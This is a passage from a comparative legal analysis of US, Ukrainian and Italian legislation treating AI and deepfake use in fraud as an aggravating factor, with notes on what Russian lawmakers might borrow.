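This is at least the second attempt. AGORA's *AI Fraud Deterrence Act* lists a November 2024 version as defunct. The current bill, H.R. 6306, went to the House Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced. PolicyRisk's bill tracker, *AI Fraud Deterrence Act*, still listed it as "introduced" in May 2026, and no later step has been confirmed. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first, because American bills, unlike those in the Duma, do not carry over to the next legislature.

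### Ukraine's fraud article

Bill No. 15379, registered in Ukraine's parliament on 3 July 2026, covers only fraud. Its sponsors are Serhiy Kuzminykh, Olena Kryvoruchkina and Heorhiy Mazurashu, deputies from President Volodymyr Zelensky's party. Part 4 of Article 190 covers graver forms of fraud, including large-scale fraud. The bill would extend it to illegal operations using information and communication systems or AI systems, according to dev.ua's *Ukraine wants to criminalize fraud using AI and deepfakes*.

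The sponsors wanted to strengthen liability, but parliament's researchers concluded that the bill does not do so. The Research Service of the Verkhovna Rada's *Informational Reference on the Draft Law of Ukraine* (2026) notes that fraud is already punishable however the offender deceives the victim, including with a deepfake. In the researchers' view, the bill only clarifies the terms of an existing qualifying feature. That may understate the bill's effect. Part 4 currently refers to "electronic computing equipment", and if courts read the new words more broadly, some phone fraudsters could fall under part 4 instead of a milder part of the article.

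The penalty for part 4 would stay the same. CPLR, a Ukrainian legal think tank, lists the penalty for parts 4 and 5 together as six to twelve years in prison with confiscation of property, so the range for part 4 alone may be lower. CPLR was criticising a different proposal, on organised fraud, but similarly argued that the Code already covers fraud committed with information technology.

The bill defines AI systems as technology that produces content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions with signs of human intellectual activity. It also names deepfakes, which it describes as tools for replacing or changing a face, a voice or text. This description is broader than most people would expect, because it would cover an altered text message.

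The Research Service opposed putting any such definition in the fraud article. Technical definitions can quickly become outdated. Ukraine will also need a separate AI law with the EU's definition as it aligns its legislation with European rules, so two different definitions could be in force at once. The Service suggested either referring to that future law or writing "using artificial intelligence technologies" without a definition. The Russian government would probably accept the first option. The second would put a term in the Criminal Code with no corresponding rules elsewhere, which is the fault the government found in the LDPR bill.

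The sponsors' bill would also have the government arrange for cybersecurity experts to verify AI-generated material in criminal cases. The researchers objected that the government has no power to set rules of evidence, which belong in the Criminal Procedure Code and the law on forensic examination, and that no Ukrainian law defines such verification. Sheikin's request that the Russian authorities decide how to confirm the use of AI could raise the same problem if a ministry tried to set the rules by issuing an instruction.

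The Research Service published its note on 17 August 2026, and no vote has been confirmed since. According to sud.ua's *Deepfake Attacks on Ukrainians*, Ukraine has no separate law on deepfakes, and the authorities mostly apply the existing fraud article.

### What Russia could borrow

| | Italy | United States | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | From the EU's AI Act | From a 2020 federal law | Written for the fraud article |
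| Crimes covered | All crimes, with special rules for three, plus a deepfake offence | Fraud, money laundering, impersonating officials | Fraud |
| Must AI have made the crime worse? | Under the general rule, it must meet one of three conditions | No | No |
| Effect on prison terms | Usually up to a third more; new ranges for the three offences; 1–5 years for the deepfake offence | No higher maximum | No new range |
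| Position in December 2026 | In force, no ruling confirmed | In committee at the last confirmed step | Registered, no vote confirmed |

Italy's law is the most useful of the three for the Russian debate because it shows that a rule for all crimes need not cover every use of AI. Alexander Bastrykin has said that courts would consider the real role of technology in a crime. The Italian parliament wrote a similar limit into the law itself. It also combined a general rule with rules for specific offences, so Russian lawmakers do not have to choose between the two.

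But the same words would have a different effect in Russia. In Italy, an ordinary aggravating circumstance allows the judge to increase the sentence by up to a third, even above the normal maximum, so the longest sentence for basic fraud rises from three years to four. The judge also weighs it against any mitigating circumstances, and if those are at least as strong, there is no increase. An Italian caller who repaid the money might therefore get no extra time.

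In Russia, a caller who repaid the money would lose the two-thirds cap even if the judge gave the cloned voice very little weight. Conditions on the use of AI therefore matter more in Russia than in Italy. If Russian lawmakers borrowed the Italian text, they would also need to change the rule on the cap or let judges disregard the use of AI, as judges already can with drunkenness.

The American bill is harder to apply to Russia. Federal maximums are so high that judges seldom reach them in ordinary fraud cases. Judges also consult sentencing guidelines, which depend largely on the sum lost and already recommend longer sentences for "sophisticated means", which could include a cloned voice. The bill's sponsors could leave prison terms unchanged because judges could already impose long sentences. A Russian judge has much less scope to do so when sentencing the man who took 200,000 rubles.

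Ukraine's Criminal Code is the closest to Russia's in structure, since it also divides offences into numbered parts with their own penalties. Ukrainian researchers mainly argue that fraud with a deepfake is already fraud. L. V. Golovko makes the same argument in Russia, but it is stronger in Ukraine because the fraud article there, unlike Russia's ordinary fraud article, already has a part with harsher penalties for using computers.
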